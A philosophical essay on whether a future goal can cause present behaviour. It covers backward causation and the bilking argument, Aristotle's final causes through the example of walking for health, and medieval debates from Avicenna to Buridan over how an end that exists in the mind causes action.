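# Can a present goal be a cause of behaviour? Final causes, purposes and the objection from backward causation

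## What it means to explain something by its goal, and why time is a problem

A teleological explanation explains something by what it is for, typically with the words "in order to" or "for the sake of". The name comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. People constantly give such explanations, as when they say that someone left early to catch a train or that the heart beats to circulate the blood. An old philosophical question is whether a goal that explains behaviour is also a cause of it, as a spark is a cause of a fire. It is hard to see how a goal could be a cause, because it seems to lie in the future and may never come about.

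The woman who left early walked out of her office at half past four to catch the train at ten past five. Suppose instead that a pipe had burst at four and her manager had sent everyone home. "She left early because a pipe burst" would then cite an event that happened before she left, and we could trace the steps from the pipe to the water on the floor, the manager's order and her departure. "She left early to catch the train" cites something that had not happened when she left. This explanation could be true even if the train never came, but the pipe explanation would be false if no pipe had burst.

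Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "goal" for three different things. It can mean the outcome, which is the later event or state that behaviour aims at (here, her boarding the 5:10). It can mean a goal representation, which is a state that exists in her now and stands for the outcome, such as a desire or an intention, presumably with some physical basis in her brain. Or it can mean the content of that representation, which is what the representation is about (that she catches the 5:10). Content is distinct from the physical state that carries it. Her husband, who hopes she will catch the 5:10, has a different brain state with the same content, and a line in her diary could also have that content. The goal representation exists at half past four, and the outcome, if it occurs at all, occurs at ten past five. The content includes a time but has no obvious date itself. So "her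 goal made her leave" is close to common sense if "goal" means the goal representation, but looks absurd if it means the outcome.

The meaning of the word "cause" has also shifted. Aristotle, whose vocabulary the debate still uses, recognised four types of thing that can answer a "why?" question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates with a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause and the statue's shape is the formal cause. The efficient cause is what starts or produces the change, which here is the sculptor or, more exactly for Aristotle, the art of bronze-casting that the sculptor exercises. The final cause is the end for the sake of which something happens. The sculptor makes the model, prepares the mould and pours the metal for the sake of the finished statue, just as someone might walk for the sake of health. The efficient cause is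 the nearest of the four to the modern "cause", although Taylor (1963) points out in *Causation* that the older idea was of a power to produce an effect and had no connection with laws or regularities. It is natural to mention the statue when explaining why the sculptor needs a mould, but it is puzzling how a statue that does not yet exist could bring the mould-making about.

### The objection in four steps

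The objection from time has four premises.

1. A teleological explanation cites an outcome.
2. To explain an event is to cite its cause.
3. The outcome comes after the behaviour.
4. No cause comes after its effect.

If the explanation is good, steps 1 and 2 imply that the outcome caused the behaviour, while steps 3 and 4 imply that it could not have. Someone could accept all four steps and conclude that teleological explanations explain nothing, but then the colleague would learn nothing about why she left from the answer "to catch the train", which is hard to believe. Anyone who wants to keep the explanation has to reject at least one step.

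Many philosophers reject step 1. On the causal account of purpose, to act for an end is to be moved, in the right way, by a present desire or representation of that end. The words "to catch the train" mention the outcome, but the desire or intention she already has at half past four explains her action. *From Teleology to Backward Causation* (Poręba, 2024) starts from a definition of this sort, on which purposive action is orderly behaviour that we can explain causally by earlier mental activity involving a representation of a future state of affairs. Others reject step 1 by replacing future outcomes with past ones. On this reading, teeth are for chewing because chewing helped the animal's ancestors to survive, and neither the teeth nor the animal has to represent anything. A further version appeals to present organisation, the contribution that a part now makes to the working of the whole.

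Non-causal accounts of purpose reject step 2. On these accounts, citing an agent's end explains the act without naming any cause of it. This view is open to them because explanation is broader than causation. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* describes explaining as answering "why?" rather than only "what?", and some answers to "why?" name no cause. A rule of chess, for example, explains why a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one. Poręba finds a non-causal form of teleology in Immanuel Kant, for whom we describe the heart *as if* its purpose were to circulate blood, without claiming that any purpose produced it. Poręba also points out that if everything with a purpose had one only in this as-if sense, there would be nothing to compare it to. The as-if reading may work for hearts, but it presupposes that someone, such as the woman with a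 train to catch, literally acts on a purpose.

Few people reject step 3. Some activities contain their own end, as when a man hums for the sake of humming, but catching a train is not one of them. Defenders of backward causation, in which a cause comes later than its effect, deny step 4.

A second objection does not depend on the order of cause and effect. Suppose the railway cancels the 5:10 at five o'clock. She still left early in order to catch it. If catching the train caused her to leave, then her leaving had a cause that never happened. Poręba notes that an action's failure does not imply that it had no purpose, or that its purpose was different from the one the agent believed it had. Israel Scheffler raised the same difficulty against theories of goal-directed machines.

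### Can a cause come after its effect?

For a long time philosophers treated step 4 as indisputable. David Hume defined a cause as an object "followed by another", and Kant held that we know independently of experience that causes precede their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), philosophers discussed the matter little before the mid-1950s, partly because no observed phenomenon seemed to require a cause later than its effect. Some physicists and philosophers have since invoked such causes to interpret results in quantum mechanics. A definition like Hume's settles little, because a defender of backward causation can restate the claim. *Bilking the bilking argument* (Roache, 2009) restates it as the claim that some causation runs in the opposite direction to some other causal processes, whatever one thinks fixes the direction of time.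 Backward causation also doesn't require anyone to change the past. A later cause would have helped to make the past what it was, just as an ordinary cause helps to make the future what it will be.

The best-known argument for step 4 is the bilking argument. To bilk is to wait for the supposed effect and then prevent its supposed cause. Max Black gave the classic example in 1956, though the word "bilking" came from Antony Flew two years earlier (Garrett 2022, *Max Black and Backwards Causation*). In Black's example, Houdini announces whether a penny will land heads or tails, someone tosses it a minute later, and Houdini is always right. Suppose that his announcements don't influence the tosses, that nothing earlier causes both, and that nothing earlier causes the announcements. The toss might then seem to cause the announcement. But once Houdini has spoken, we can decline to toss the penny,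 and then there is no toss to have caused his announcement. Black thought it hardly intelligible that announcements of exactly the same kind should sometimes have a later cause and sometimes not.

Black had a second argument, which he thought was better. Suppose someone learns to toss a penny so that it lands as she chooses. She waits for Houdini's answer, then tries to make the penny land the other way. If she can do this, Houdini will not always be right, so the case as described is impossible. If she finds she can't, his answer is somehow controlling the toss, which is a strange kind of forward causation.

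Garrett thinks that both arguments fail. Against the first, he replies that events of one kind often have different causes on different occasions. For example, one switch normally keeps a light on, and when it is off a backup switch takes over. So perhaps the toss causes the announcement when there is a toss, and the act of preventing the toss causes it when there is none. Against the second, he replies that even if someone can make the penny contradict Houdini, it doesn't follow that anyone ever does. If someone sometimes does, the tosses may still cause the announcements on all the other occasions. Garrett admits that his first reply has a bizarre consequence: anything that stopped the toss, including forgetfulness, the tosser's death or lightning, would have to be a cause of what Houdini had said a minute before. But he needs to show only that backward causation is possible, because Black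 claimed that it was impossible.

Michael Dummett had defended the coherence of backward causation since 1954, most fully in *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett, 1964). He first imagines observers who cannot intervene, a kind of intelligent tree, watching a world like ours in reverse. An apple rolls along the ground, gathers speed, leaps into the air and attaches itself to a branch of an apple tree. The earlier movements of the soil don't explain why the apple always ends up on an apple tree, but explanations that work back from the later event would succeed. Dummett concludes that backward causation presents no special conceptual difficulty for mere observers. Ben-Yami (2007), in *The impossibility of backwards causation*, replies that explanation in such a world does not require backward causation. Against a similar case, he also argues that the observers' inability to interfere is an accident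 of their position. If they could interfere, they could bilk, meaning they could prevent the later cause after seeing its supposed effect, and the nature of the causal processes is the same whether they interfere or not.

Roache tries to meet this by including bilkers in her example. She imagines two regions separated by a wall, with causation running in opposite directions, so that the people in each region see the other's events in reverse. The wall breaks, and a sceptic from each side crosses over to bilk. Neither side's direction of time is privileged, so if one sceptic can succeed, so can the other. But each one's success would show that the other's home region has a merely apparent causal order, so they cannot both succeed. Roache infers that neither can. The argument is ingenious, but it stipulates from the start that causation runs both ways in this world, which Ben-Yami would refuse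 to grant.

The problem is harder when agents are involved, because they act for purposes. Dummett holds that if one event causes another, and we can bring about the first, it must make sense to do so in order that the second should occur. Anyone who believes in backward causation must therefore make sense of doing something now in order that something else should already have happened. In his example, a tribe's young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and take two days to return. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, though by the last two the hunt is over and they have already been brave or cowardly. An objector tells him that the dancing is superfluous if they have been brave and useless if they have not. Dummett answers that if this argument is sound, so is that of the fatalist in wartime London, who said that going to the air-raid shelter was useless if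 the bomb would kill you and superfluous if it would not.

A better challenge is to ask the chief to dance after observers have reported that the men were cowards. This is bilking in reverse, since the challenger starts with the supposed effect absent and asks for the cause. If the chief dances and the report stands, the link between dancing and bravery weakens. If he tries to dance but cannot move his limbs, dancing was never fully in his power. Dummett adds a third possibility, that the chief dances and the observers turn out to have lied. If that happened often enough, the chief could go on believing both that his dancing goes with earlier bravery and that he can dance whenever he chooses. He would have to abandon the belief that he can find out what the young men did independently of whether he intends to dance. No one can hold all three beliefs through every such series of trials. Most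 people would give up one of the first two, but Dummett sees no argument that would force the chief to do so. Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, complains that critics, including Ben-Yami, have wrongly taken Dummett's case to work only for agents who do not know whether the past event occurred.

Step 4, then, is probably not a truth of logic. But it rests on the belief that in everyday life we can learn what has happened without first deciding what to do about it, and people have excellent reason to believe that.

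### Why backward causation would not help

Suppose that step 4 is false and that the woman catches her train. Leaving early is one of the causes of her catching it, which is why she leaves early. If catching the train were also a cause of her leaving early, every successful action would form a causal loop. Hugh Mellor argued that such loops are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply that uses his own definition of causation, by which a cause makes its effect more probable. Suppose two events both occur with probability 0.7, and each of the other three combinations (only the first occurs, only the second, neither) has a probability of 0.1. Each event then has a probability of 7/8 given the other and 1/2 without it, so each makes the other more probable. This is a weak defence of loops, because any two positively correlated events raise each other's probability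 in this sense. Even if loops are possible, a loop by itself does not explain why she both left early and caught the train rather than doing neither.

The day the train is cancelled is a bigger problem for backward causation. A cause has to exist at some time in order to act, so backward causation requires a future that is as real as the past. But even if the future is that real, the woman never catches the 5:10 that day, so catching it can't have caused her to leave. Bilking experiments like this happen all the time in everyday life, when something prevents the supposed cause after its effect has already occurred.

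Garrett's reply to Black could be made here too. Perhaps catching the train causes her to leave early on the days she catches it, and the cancellation causes her to leave early on the days it is cancelled. Her leaving would then always have a later cause, but that cause would not always explain it by her goal, because she did not leave early so that the railway would cancel her train. Her purpose was the same on both kinds of day, so whatever explains her leaving as an attempt to catch the train must exist on both.

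Poręba takes backward causation more seriously than most, but even he doubts that the intended outcome can causally shape the action. He leaves open that some more complicated arrangement of future events might. But he says any such theory must give overlapping explanations of successful and failed actions, just as a theory of perception has to cover illusions as well as accurate seeing. Explaining her action by her intention to catch the 5:10 easily meets this requirement, since she has that intention at half past four whether or not the train runs.

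## A walk after dinner: Aristotle's account of the final cause

One of Aristotle's examples of a final cause, in the chapter that sets out the four causes (*Physics* II.3), is a man who walks for his health. Asked why he is walking, we answer "to be healthy", and Aristotle remarks that we then think we have given the cause. Like the woman leaving early for her train, the man wants something that may never come about. But Aristotle calls health a cause of the walk without apparent hesitation, so either he overlooked the problem of time or he meant something by "cause" that does not raise it.

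### What the walk does and what health does

Aristotle gives the example in more detail in *Posterior Analytics* II.11, part of his treatise on scientific proof. The man now walks after dinner, and Aristotle uses C for this walking, B for the food's not remaining at the mouth of the stomach, and A for being healthy. Food that stays at the top of the stomach is bad for the man, and walking makes it go down.

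The link between C and B is efficient causation, since the man's walking makes the food descend. The link between B and A is different. Aristotle says that being in state B is what being healthy is. For a man who has just eaten a large dinner, the food's going down is what health amounts to that evening, not an event that produces health later. For a patient with a tumour, health might amount to having the tumour out, and a surgeon's cutting would take the place of the walk.

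If the walk produces health, it is not obvious what health itself contributes. Klaus Corcilius, a scholar of Aristotle's theory of animal movement, reads health as the cause of the steps' goodness, not as something that acts. Aristotle himself draws this distinction in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he says that healthy things, such as walks, are efficient causes of health's existence but not of its goodness. He adds that only a sophist would try to prove that health is good. A doctor takes its goodness for granted and works out which other things are good because they lead to it. On this account, the walk is good because it leads to health.

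Aristotle's view of how "why?" questions end is part of the case for this reading. In *Posterior Analytics* I.24, a man comes to get money so that he can pay a debt, and he wants to pay the debt so as not to act unjustly. We stop asking there, and Aristotle says that we then know best why the man came. If avoiding injustice were good only as a means to something else, we would have to keep asking. A final cause that really explains must therefore be good in itself, and it explains the actions done for its sake by making them worth doing. Walking round the garden after dinner, for example, is neither good nor bad unless it serves health or some other end.

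Corcilius adds that an end of this sort has to be a universal. The man's end is health, and the descent of this dinner is only tonight's instance of it. This already weakens the objection from time a little, because health in general has no date, and only a particular instance of it lies in the man's future.

### Which term carries the explanation

Aristotle thinks that a scientific explanation can take the form of a syllogism, an argument in which two premises share a "middle term" that drops out of the conclusion. Peramatzis (2019), in *Posterior Analytics II.11, 94b8-26*, uses Aristotle's explanation of thunder as a comparison. Noise belongs to the quenching of fire, the quenching of fire belongs to the clouds, and so noise belongs to the clouds. The quenching of fire is the middle term, and it is also the cause. Aristotle opens II.11 by claiming that each of the four causes can serve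 as a middle term, so one would expect to find health in the middle of the example about the walk. But the syllogism seems to run like this:

- Being healthy belongs to food's descending.
- Food's descending belongs to walking after dinner.
- So being healthy belongs to walking after dinner.

The middle term is the descent of the food. If "belongs to" means "results from" in both premises, this is just a chain of efficient causes, and it is hard to see why Aristotle offers it as an example of a final cause.

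W. D. Ross, who edited the text in 1949, suggested that the middle term in the explanation of the man's walk is something like "desiring health". This man desires health, walking after dinner produces health, and so he walks after dinner. That would put Aristotle close to the modern causal account of purpose, since a desire is an efficient cause that exists before the walk. Peramatzis agrees that the man's reason for walking is hard to turn into a syllogism without mentioning desire or choice. But he doubts that Aristotle was trying to do so here, because the surrounding chapters are about scientific proofs, such as those of thunder and eclipses, not people's decisions.

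Ross followed the Renaissance commentator Julius Pacius in finding two syllogisms in the full example with the stomach. One is the chain of efficient causes above, and the other, which Aristotle only implies, has health as its middle term. Robert Bolton finds only one. On his reading, health simply is the descent of the food, which makes the final cause the middle term but reduces it to some foodstuffs and their downward motion. Monte Johnson also finds one syllogism, but he rearranges it. He thinks Aristotle treats being healthy and food's descending as interchangeable for the purposes of the example. The argument is then that food's descending belongs to being healthy, being healthy belongs to walking after dinner, and therefore food's descending belongs to walking after dinner.

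Mariska Leunissen accepts that the middle term is an efficient cause and thinks it should be. In her view, Aristotle's proofs in natural science follow the order in which causes operate, and ends never come first in time. The inquiry begins with the end, when we notice that the man is healthy and ask what made him so. Peramatzis objects that this imposes a restrictive, Humean idea of causation on Aristotle, who treats ends as principles from which we can explain other facts.

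Peramatzis proposes that "being healthy" in this passage means having healthy digestion. We define digestive health as the descent of food, but we can't say why that counts as health without referring to the health of the whole body. The middle term is therefore already an end, and we need neither a second syllogism nor a rearranged one. This seems the best of the readings. It explains why Aristotle calls the food's descent a sort of account of what being healthy is, and it avoids an awkwardness in Johnson's version, since a man with a fever might digest his dinner well.

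The readings disagree about how much an end can explain, but none implies that the man's later health produces his walk. Leunissen treats the fact that health comes later as a reason not to make it the middle term of the proof. Peramatzis thinks it belongs there because we need it to define what the walk brings about. Aristotle had not overlooked the problem of time, since he ends the passage by noting that with an efficient cause the middle term has to come about first, whereas here the walk comes first and the end comes last.

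### How the man gets out of his chair

Many people would benefit from a walk after dinner but don't take one. If health only makes the walk good, something else must cause it. Aristotle discusses this question in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*) III.10 and in *De Motu Animalium* (*On the Motion of Animals*), a treatise on how the soul moves the body. Elsewhere he calls this "a most difficult problem".

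Aristotle's own theories make it difficult to explain how the soul moves the body. He uses "soul" to mean the basic capacities of a living thing, such as nourishing itself, perceiving and thinking, rather than a ghostly occupant of the body. A capacity has no size and cannot move around, so he could not agree with most of his predecessors that the soul is itself in motion and passes its motion on to the body. He also held that nothing strictly moves itself, because a mover must be distinct from what it moves. An animal that gets up and walks must therefore contain something that moves it without itself moving, an instrument that moves and passes the movement on, and a body that moves as a result.

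In *De Anima* III.10, the object of desire is the unmoved mover. It moves the animal without itself changing, because the animal grasps it in thought or imagination (*phantasia*, a capacity for mental representation that many animals share with us). Desire is the instrument, and the animal is what is moved.

Corcilius describes three stages of the process in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025). The first is awareness. In the simplest case, an animal perceives something good or bad for it, such as food. In the after-dinner case, the man thinks of his health, or of the relief of having his food go down, and sees that a walk is possible.

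The next stage is desire, which for Aristotle is partly a change in the body. An animal feels pleasure and warms when it perceives something good for its survival, and feels pain and chills when it perceives something harmful. The heating or chilling makes the "connate pneuma", a gaseous substance near the heart, expand or contract, which turns the change in temperature into mechanical force. The change in temperature also alters the flesh around the joints, preparing them for movement. Aristotle compares the whole sequence to automatic puppets and says that it happens almost at once.

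In the last stage, the force works on the man's tendons and joints, and he gets up and walks. The physiology is wrong, but the order of events does not depend on it. Nothing in the sequence comes later than the walk. The man has both the awareness and the desire when he gets up, and his digested dinner is not one of the things that move him.

*De Motu Animalium* 7 compares the start of this process to drawing a conclusion. When we accept the premises of a proof, we accept what follows. Aristotle says that when a man thinks that every human being should walk and that he is a human being, he immediately walks. Scholars call this a practical syllogism, though Aristotle does not use the phrase. One premise concerns something good, the other concerns what is possible here and now, and the action takes the place of the conclusion.

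Corcilius thinks that the practical syllogism, traditionally read as an illustration of human deliberation, illustrates how awareness triggers desire, and that it applies equally to an animal that wants food and sees some. On this view a man may need to deliberate to discover that a walk would help, but once he has, the same mechanism operates in him as in any other animal. He also has to regard the walk as something he can do, because even a very strong wish for something impossible, such as living for ever, would not by itself make him act.

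### The object of desire or the awareness of it

When Aristotle says that the object of desire moves the animal, he could mean the thing itself or the animal's awareness of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Corcilius defends the second reading. He writes that, strictly speaking, the first mover is the mental act of perceiving, imagining or thinking of an object, provided that this leads to desire. He refers to a 1992 essay by Henry Richardson for discussion of the other reading, on which the first mover is the external object.

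Aristotle's wording gives the external reading some support. He says that the object of desire causes movement, and a few lines later he calls the unmoved mover "the practical good", meaning a good that someone can bring about by acting. Neither phrase naturally describes an act of awareness. His theory of perception also says that objects act on the senses, so a piece of meat comes earlier in the causal chain than a dog's seeing it.

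But Aristotle immediately adds that the object moves the animal only when the animal grasps it. Meat that the dog has not noticed does not move the dog. Aristotle also says that there are several unmoved movers, which Corcilius explains by the fact that perception, imagination and thought can each be one. And Aristotle is trying to explain how animals move themselves. If the first mover were a piece of meat on the floor, it would be natural to say that the meat moved the dog rather than that the dog moved itself.

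The entry is not entirely consistent on this point. When Corcilius lists the three items from *De Motu Animalium* 6, he gives the unmoved mover as the object "insofar as it is cognized", which is slightly different from the act of cognising it. The difference matters little for the dog, which sees the meat in front of it, but much more for the man after dinner, because the health he wants is not yet there to perceive.

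Aristotle says in the same chapter that a merely apparent good can take the place of a real one. Suppose the man has a stomach complaint that walking makes worse. He doesn't know this, so he walks in order to be healthy, just as he would if walking helped. There is no good result, now or later, to move him. As with the woman whose train was cancelled, he must be moved by something he shares with a man whose walk does help. The obvious candidate is that both think of the walk as good.

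A defender of the external reading could reply that an apparent good is often a real object. A poisonous berry that looks good to a bird is really there, affecting the bird's eyes, and the bird is mistaken only about whether it is good. This reply seems right about the berry, but it does not help with the walk. The man's dinner and stomach exist, but they are not what he is after, and nothing else outside him plays the berry's role. So apparent goods do not refute the external reading for objects an animal can perceive, but they make it very implausible for ends that have not yet come about.

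The same case also challenges the idea that an end causes the steps toward it to be good. If the walk harms the man, health has not made it good, yet he is still walking for the sake of health. Corcilius answers that the man is right to think health good but has misjudged what would bring it about tonight. This answer works for bad advice about digestion. It is less convincing for someone who wants a thing that is not worth having, such as a man who walks past his neighbour's window every evening to humiliate him. Corcilius has to say that anyone with such an aim is pursuing some genuinely good end badly, perhaps pleasure or honour. Aristotle may well have believed this, but it needs more defence than the example of the walk provides.

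### Does a final cause act backwards?

Critics have often accused Aristotle of putting effects before their causes. A common reply is that the accusation depends on translating *aitia*, his word for all four causes, as "cause". Since each of the four answers a "why?" question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Aristotle and causality suggests that it can be useful to think of them as types of explanation. If so, calling health a cause of the walk does not imply that health produced it, and Aristotle would reject the premise that explaining an event means citing its cause in the modern sense.

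This also explains why he accepts that two things can cause each other. In *Physics* II.3 he says that exercise is a cause of fitness, as the source of the change, and that fitness is a cause of exercise, as its end. Only the exercise produces anything, so there is no causal loop of the kind that backward causation requires.

Hennig (2009) argues in *The Four Causes* that the final cause of a change is its "limit", the course that changes of that kind typically take when complete. On this account, a final cause is not a later event. When a beaver bites into a trunk in order to fell a tree, felling the tree is what the biting amounts to if all goes well. The spread of a fire has a direction but no final cause, because nothing would count as its completion. A change can also fall short of its limit. A beaver frightened away halfway through was still felling a tree.

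Hennig's account handles failure well, but it fits the walk less closely than it fits the beaver. A walk round the garden is complete as a walk whether or not the food goes down. But Hennig allows that one process can happen for the sake of the limit of another to which it typically contributes. The walk would then be for the sake of healthy digestion, even on a night when it did no good.

A more direct obstacle to backward causation is Aristotle's claim in *Posterior Analytics* II.12 that a cause must match what it explains in tense, so that the cause of something present is present and the cause of something future is future. In *Aitiai as Middle Terms*, Hennig connects this with his view that to state an *aitia* is to redescribe the thing being explained. For example, the moon is bright on one side because it receives light from the sun, and both descriptions are true of the moon at the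 same time. Similarly, one might explain the man's walking by redescribing it as taking care of his digestion, which he is doing now. On this view, future health could not be the *aitia* of a present walk.

This argument may exclude too much. Hennig points out that the rule also implies that we cannot explain anything present by something past, so it excludes ordinary earlier causes too. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Aristotle's remark, one chapter before, that the end comes last in the example of the walk. Aristotle does not say so, but perhaps the end that comes last is the particular state of the man's stomach, and the *aitia* is the kind of thing he is doing.

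Others think that calling Aristotle's causes "explanations" makes them sound too much like things people say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Nathanael Stein's warning that the causes are ways of explaining only derivatively, because some parts of the natural world really do explain others. On this view, Aristotle means that health itself is responsible for the walk, whether or not anyone asks about it. In *De Motu Animalium* 6 he says that the end among the things we can do "imparts motion" because something else is for its sake. That would be an odd phrase to choose if he meant only that mentioning the end answers a question.

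In *On Generation and Corruption* I.7, however, Aristotle denies that the end for the sake of which something happens is productive. He says that health, for example, is productive only metaphorically. The passages are compatible if health moves the man only through his thinking of it. He thinks of it before he gets up, so the cause does not come later than its effect. When health explains the walk by making it worth taking, it produces nothing. Aristotle is therefore not committed to backward causation, which would require the later state of the man's stomach to produce the earlier walk.

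Aristotle need not have meant only the thought of health by "health". He gives the sculptor's art as the efficient cause of the bronze statue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that this explanation does not depend on the sculptor's beliefs or desires. We can say that the mould is for the sake of the statue without mentioning anyone's desires. Aristotle also says in *Physics* II.8 that an animal's teeth grow for the sake of biting and chewing, though the animal need not think of chewing for them to grow. So although the man's awareness of his health is part of how he comes to walk, awareness of a goal can't be what makes something a final cause in general.

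## A man on his way to the baths: how medieval philosophers let a future end be a cause

Unlike Aristotle, most medieval philosophers held that an end can be a cause only if some mind grasps it. They debated how an end that exists only in someone's thoughts could make anything happen.

Averroës (Ibn Rushd), a twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba who wrote long commentaries on Aristotle, gave the example of a man who wants a bath. The man thinks of the hammam, or public bath-house, desires it, and walks there. John Duns Scotus, who taught at Oxford and Paris around 1300, stated the problem with such cases as a dilemma. If the end exists, it is not an end, because an end is something still to be achieved. If it does not exist, it cannot be a cause, because "a non-being is the cause of nothing". Robert Pasnau discusses this dilemma in an essay in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality*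 (Perler, 2001).

The man is walking in order to get into the water, and he hasn't done that yet. So the dilemma still applies to him, even though the bath-house is already standing when he leaves home.

### The thought of the bath and the bath as thought of

The most influential answer came from Avicenna (Ibn Sina), a Persian philosopher and physician of the early eleventh century. He asked why the end should count as a prior cause when it is the effect of all the other causes. He answered that the end is "the cause of the causes" as it exists in the soul, and their effect as it exists in the world. The bath in the man's mind makes him want to bathe, the desire makes him walk, and the walk leads to a real bath.

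In a sense, then, the bath is a cause of its own coming into existence. The process starts with a bath in the mind and ends with a bath in the hammam, so it is not a causal loop. But why does Avicenna count these as one bath in two places, rather than as a thought and a bath?

His reason lies in his theory of thought, in which the forms of things exist in the soul when we think about them. The nature of a human being, for example, does not in itself include existing in the world or in someone's mind, so it can exist in both. The same would be true of the nature of a bath. Some Aristotelians went further and said that the soul becomes the things it understands. Avicenna ridiculed that claim, because a soul that turned into something else would no longer exist.

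Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave a shorter answer. At the start of the second part of his *Summa theologiae*, he considers an objection that Spinoza later revived, that an end cannot be a cause because a cause comes first and an end comes last. He replies that the end is last in execution but first in the agent's intention. The man has the bath in mind before he sets out, even though getting into it is the last thing he does.

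Aquinas could mean that the thought of the bath causes the walk, or that the bath, as thought of, causes the walk. On the first reading, the cause is a state of the man, a goal representation, and the bath itself causes nothing. Pasnau calls this the "concessive" approach, because it concedes to the objector that ends are not causes. On the second reading, the bath itself moves the man, through his thinking of it. Similarly, a letter can upset someone only if she reads it, but we would still say that the letter upset her. However, the letter exists before she reads it, while the man's bath does not yet exist outside his thoughts.

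According to Pasnau, Aquinas neither concedes that the end is not a cause nor says that what we call the final cause is really the agent's intention. Later in the same question, Aquinas insists that the end is a principle of human actions. In *De principiis naturae*, a summary of Aristotle's physics, he says that the end exists only as a result of what the agent does, but we still call it the cause of the agent's acting because the agent acts only through the thought of it.

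Pasnau finds no ambiguity in this last passage. That seems too strong, because someone could call the end a cause in this way and mean only that the thought of the end is a cause. His reading is more convincing if Aquinas was abbreviating Avicenna, who believed that the end itself exists in the mind. But the historian Anneliese Maier took even Avicenna to mean that the final cause is the representation of the goal. Pasnau thinks she missed the point, though he admits that he and Maier both relied on a single text in translation.

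Scotus defended Avicenna's answer and tried to explain what kind of existence the bath has in the man's mind. He called it "objective" existence, meaning existence as the object of a thought, which is almost the reverse of what the word suggests now. He needed this kind of existence to explain thought and perception in general. The sun shines on a rock, but the rock isn't aware of it, so when a person sees the sun, it must be present to her in some way beyond shining on her. This lets Scotus answer his own dilemma. The bath does not exist in the outside world, so the man has yet to achieve it. But it does exist in his thoughts, and Scotus insists that this existence is real, so the bath can be a cause.

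Scotus's answer requires the same bath to be absent from the hammam and present in the man's mind. If the bath in his mind is real enough to move him, it is hard to see how it differs from his thought. If it is less real than that (and Scotus elsewhere calls this kind of existence "diminished"), Scotus faces the second half of the dilemma again.

### If the bath-house has burnt down

Averroës agreed that the bath has one form in the soul and another outside it, but he gave them different roles. The form in the soul is the efficient cause of the man's desire and of his walking, while the form outside the soul is the end of the walk and does not produce it. The man wants the actual bath, since he already has the bath in his mind.

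In *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, Pasnau (2020) concludes that the disagreement between Avicenna and Averroës is mainly verbal. Both distinguish the bath in the mind from the bath in the world. Both think the man is after the real bath, and acts because he conceives of it and desires it. They differ over which bath to call the final cause. Pasnau adds that the choice has some consequences, since it affects whether we think something non-existent can be a "cause".

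We can test this verdict by supposing that the bath-house burnt down during the night and nobody has told the man. He thinks of the hot water and sets off as usual. For Avicenna, the man's walk still has a final cause, because the bath exists in his mind. For Averroës, the walk still has an efficient cause, because the form in the soul makes the man walk. But Averroës located the final cause outside the soul, and there is no longer a bath there. There is no future bath either, since the man is not going to have one this morning.

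Averroës could say that the walk has no final cause that day, which would be odd, because the man would say he was going for a bath and we would agree. Alternatively, Averroës could say that the final cause is a bath that never exists. Avicenna does not have to choose between these, but the fire creates a smaller difficulty for him too. The man is disappointed when he turns the corner and sees the ashes, although the bath in his mind is unharmed, so the bath in his mind was not what he was after.

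So Pasnau's verdict seems right about what makes the man walk. Neither philosopher thinks the building pulls him along the street, and both would expect him to walk the same way until he sees the ruins. The verdict is less convincing about causes. If a cause is anything that answers a "why?" question, it matters little whether we call the bath in his mind or the burned one the cause. But if a cause must exist in order to cause anything, Averroës's final cause is not a cause on the day of the fire, and the two philosophers really do disagree.

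### Ockham and causes that do not exist

William of Ockham, an English Franciscan of the early fourteenth century, took Averroës's side and accepted the consequence. His main argument was that someone who walks for the sake of health loves real health, not health as it exists in his soul, and walks in order to have it. Likewise, if the bather's end were the bath in his mind, he would have reached it before he set out.

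This argument comes from a text based on a student's notes, and Pasnau warns that the student was unsympathetic and only marginally competent. But Ockham takes the same position in his *Quodlibetal Questions*, where he says that the end's reality "need not exist when the effect is caused". He rejects as false the objection that what does not exist causes nothing, because it holds only for nonexistent things that nobody loves or desires. He also points out that a man can desire a real bath when none exists, just as Homer can exist in our thoughts without existing in reality.

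Pasnau defends Ockham on this point in an earlier essay. Being motivated by the future seems no more mysterious than fearing it or desiring things in it. Insisting that only my idea of the future can motivate me is like insisting that I can't think about a non-existent thing, only about my idea of it.

The comparison works better for explaining what the man is after than for explaining what causes his walk. I can think about Homer without Homer affecting me now, but a cause of the walk has to make some difference to whether the man walks. Ockham accepted something like this. While discussing final causes, he wrote that a true cause is one whose effect occurs when the cause is present and does not occur when it is absent. Pasnau remarks that it is not clear how a final cause could satisfy this condition. The burnt bath-house does not satisfy it, since the man walks anyway.

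Ockham also admitted that it is harder to explain how final causes work than how the other three kinds do. He thought that an end moves someone just in the sense that the person loves it and acts for its sake. Nothing passes from the end to the person, so it moves him only "metaphorically", a word he and his predecessors took from Aristotle. But if the bath moves the man only in this sense, the cause may seem to be his love, with the bath being what he loves.

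### Buridan's old woman

John Buridan (c. 1300–1361), who taught in the arts faculty at Paris, drew that conclusion. He began by conceding that everybody talks as if ends were causes. If you ask an old woman why she is going to church or to the market, she will say she is going for the sake of hearing mass or buying a tunic. Buridan thought we should not dismiss a belief that comes so naturally to people, but need not take it literally.

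According to *Buridan's Radical View of Final Causality and Its Influence* (2023), Buridan's main objection was that a cause must exist before its effect. He used the example of a doctor who wants to heal Socrates. In a passage that Åkerlund translates in *Models of Finality*, Buridan argues that the doctor's intention does not depend on Socrates' future health, both because that health is nothing and because it may be impossible for Socrates to recover.

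The second reason is better. Ockham would reject the first, because he denied that a cause has to exist. But he would have to admit that a doctor who cannot tell an incurable patient from a curable one treats both in the same way, just as the bather walks in the same way to a bath-house that has burnt down. The doctor's later success or failure makes no difference to her intention.

Buridan therefore recommended understanding these explanations differently. The old woman should say that she wants or intends to hear mass, and that desire causes her to go. Likewise, the bather's desire for a bath causes his walk. This is the concessive approach that Pasnau says Aquinas avoided, and is close to the modern causal account of purpose.

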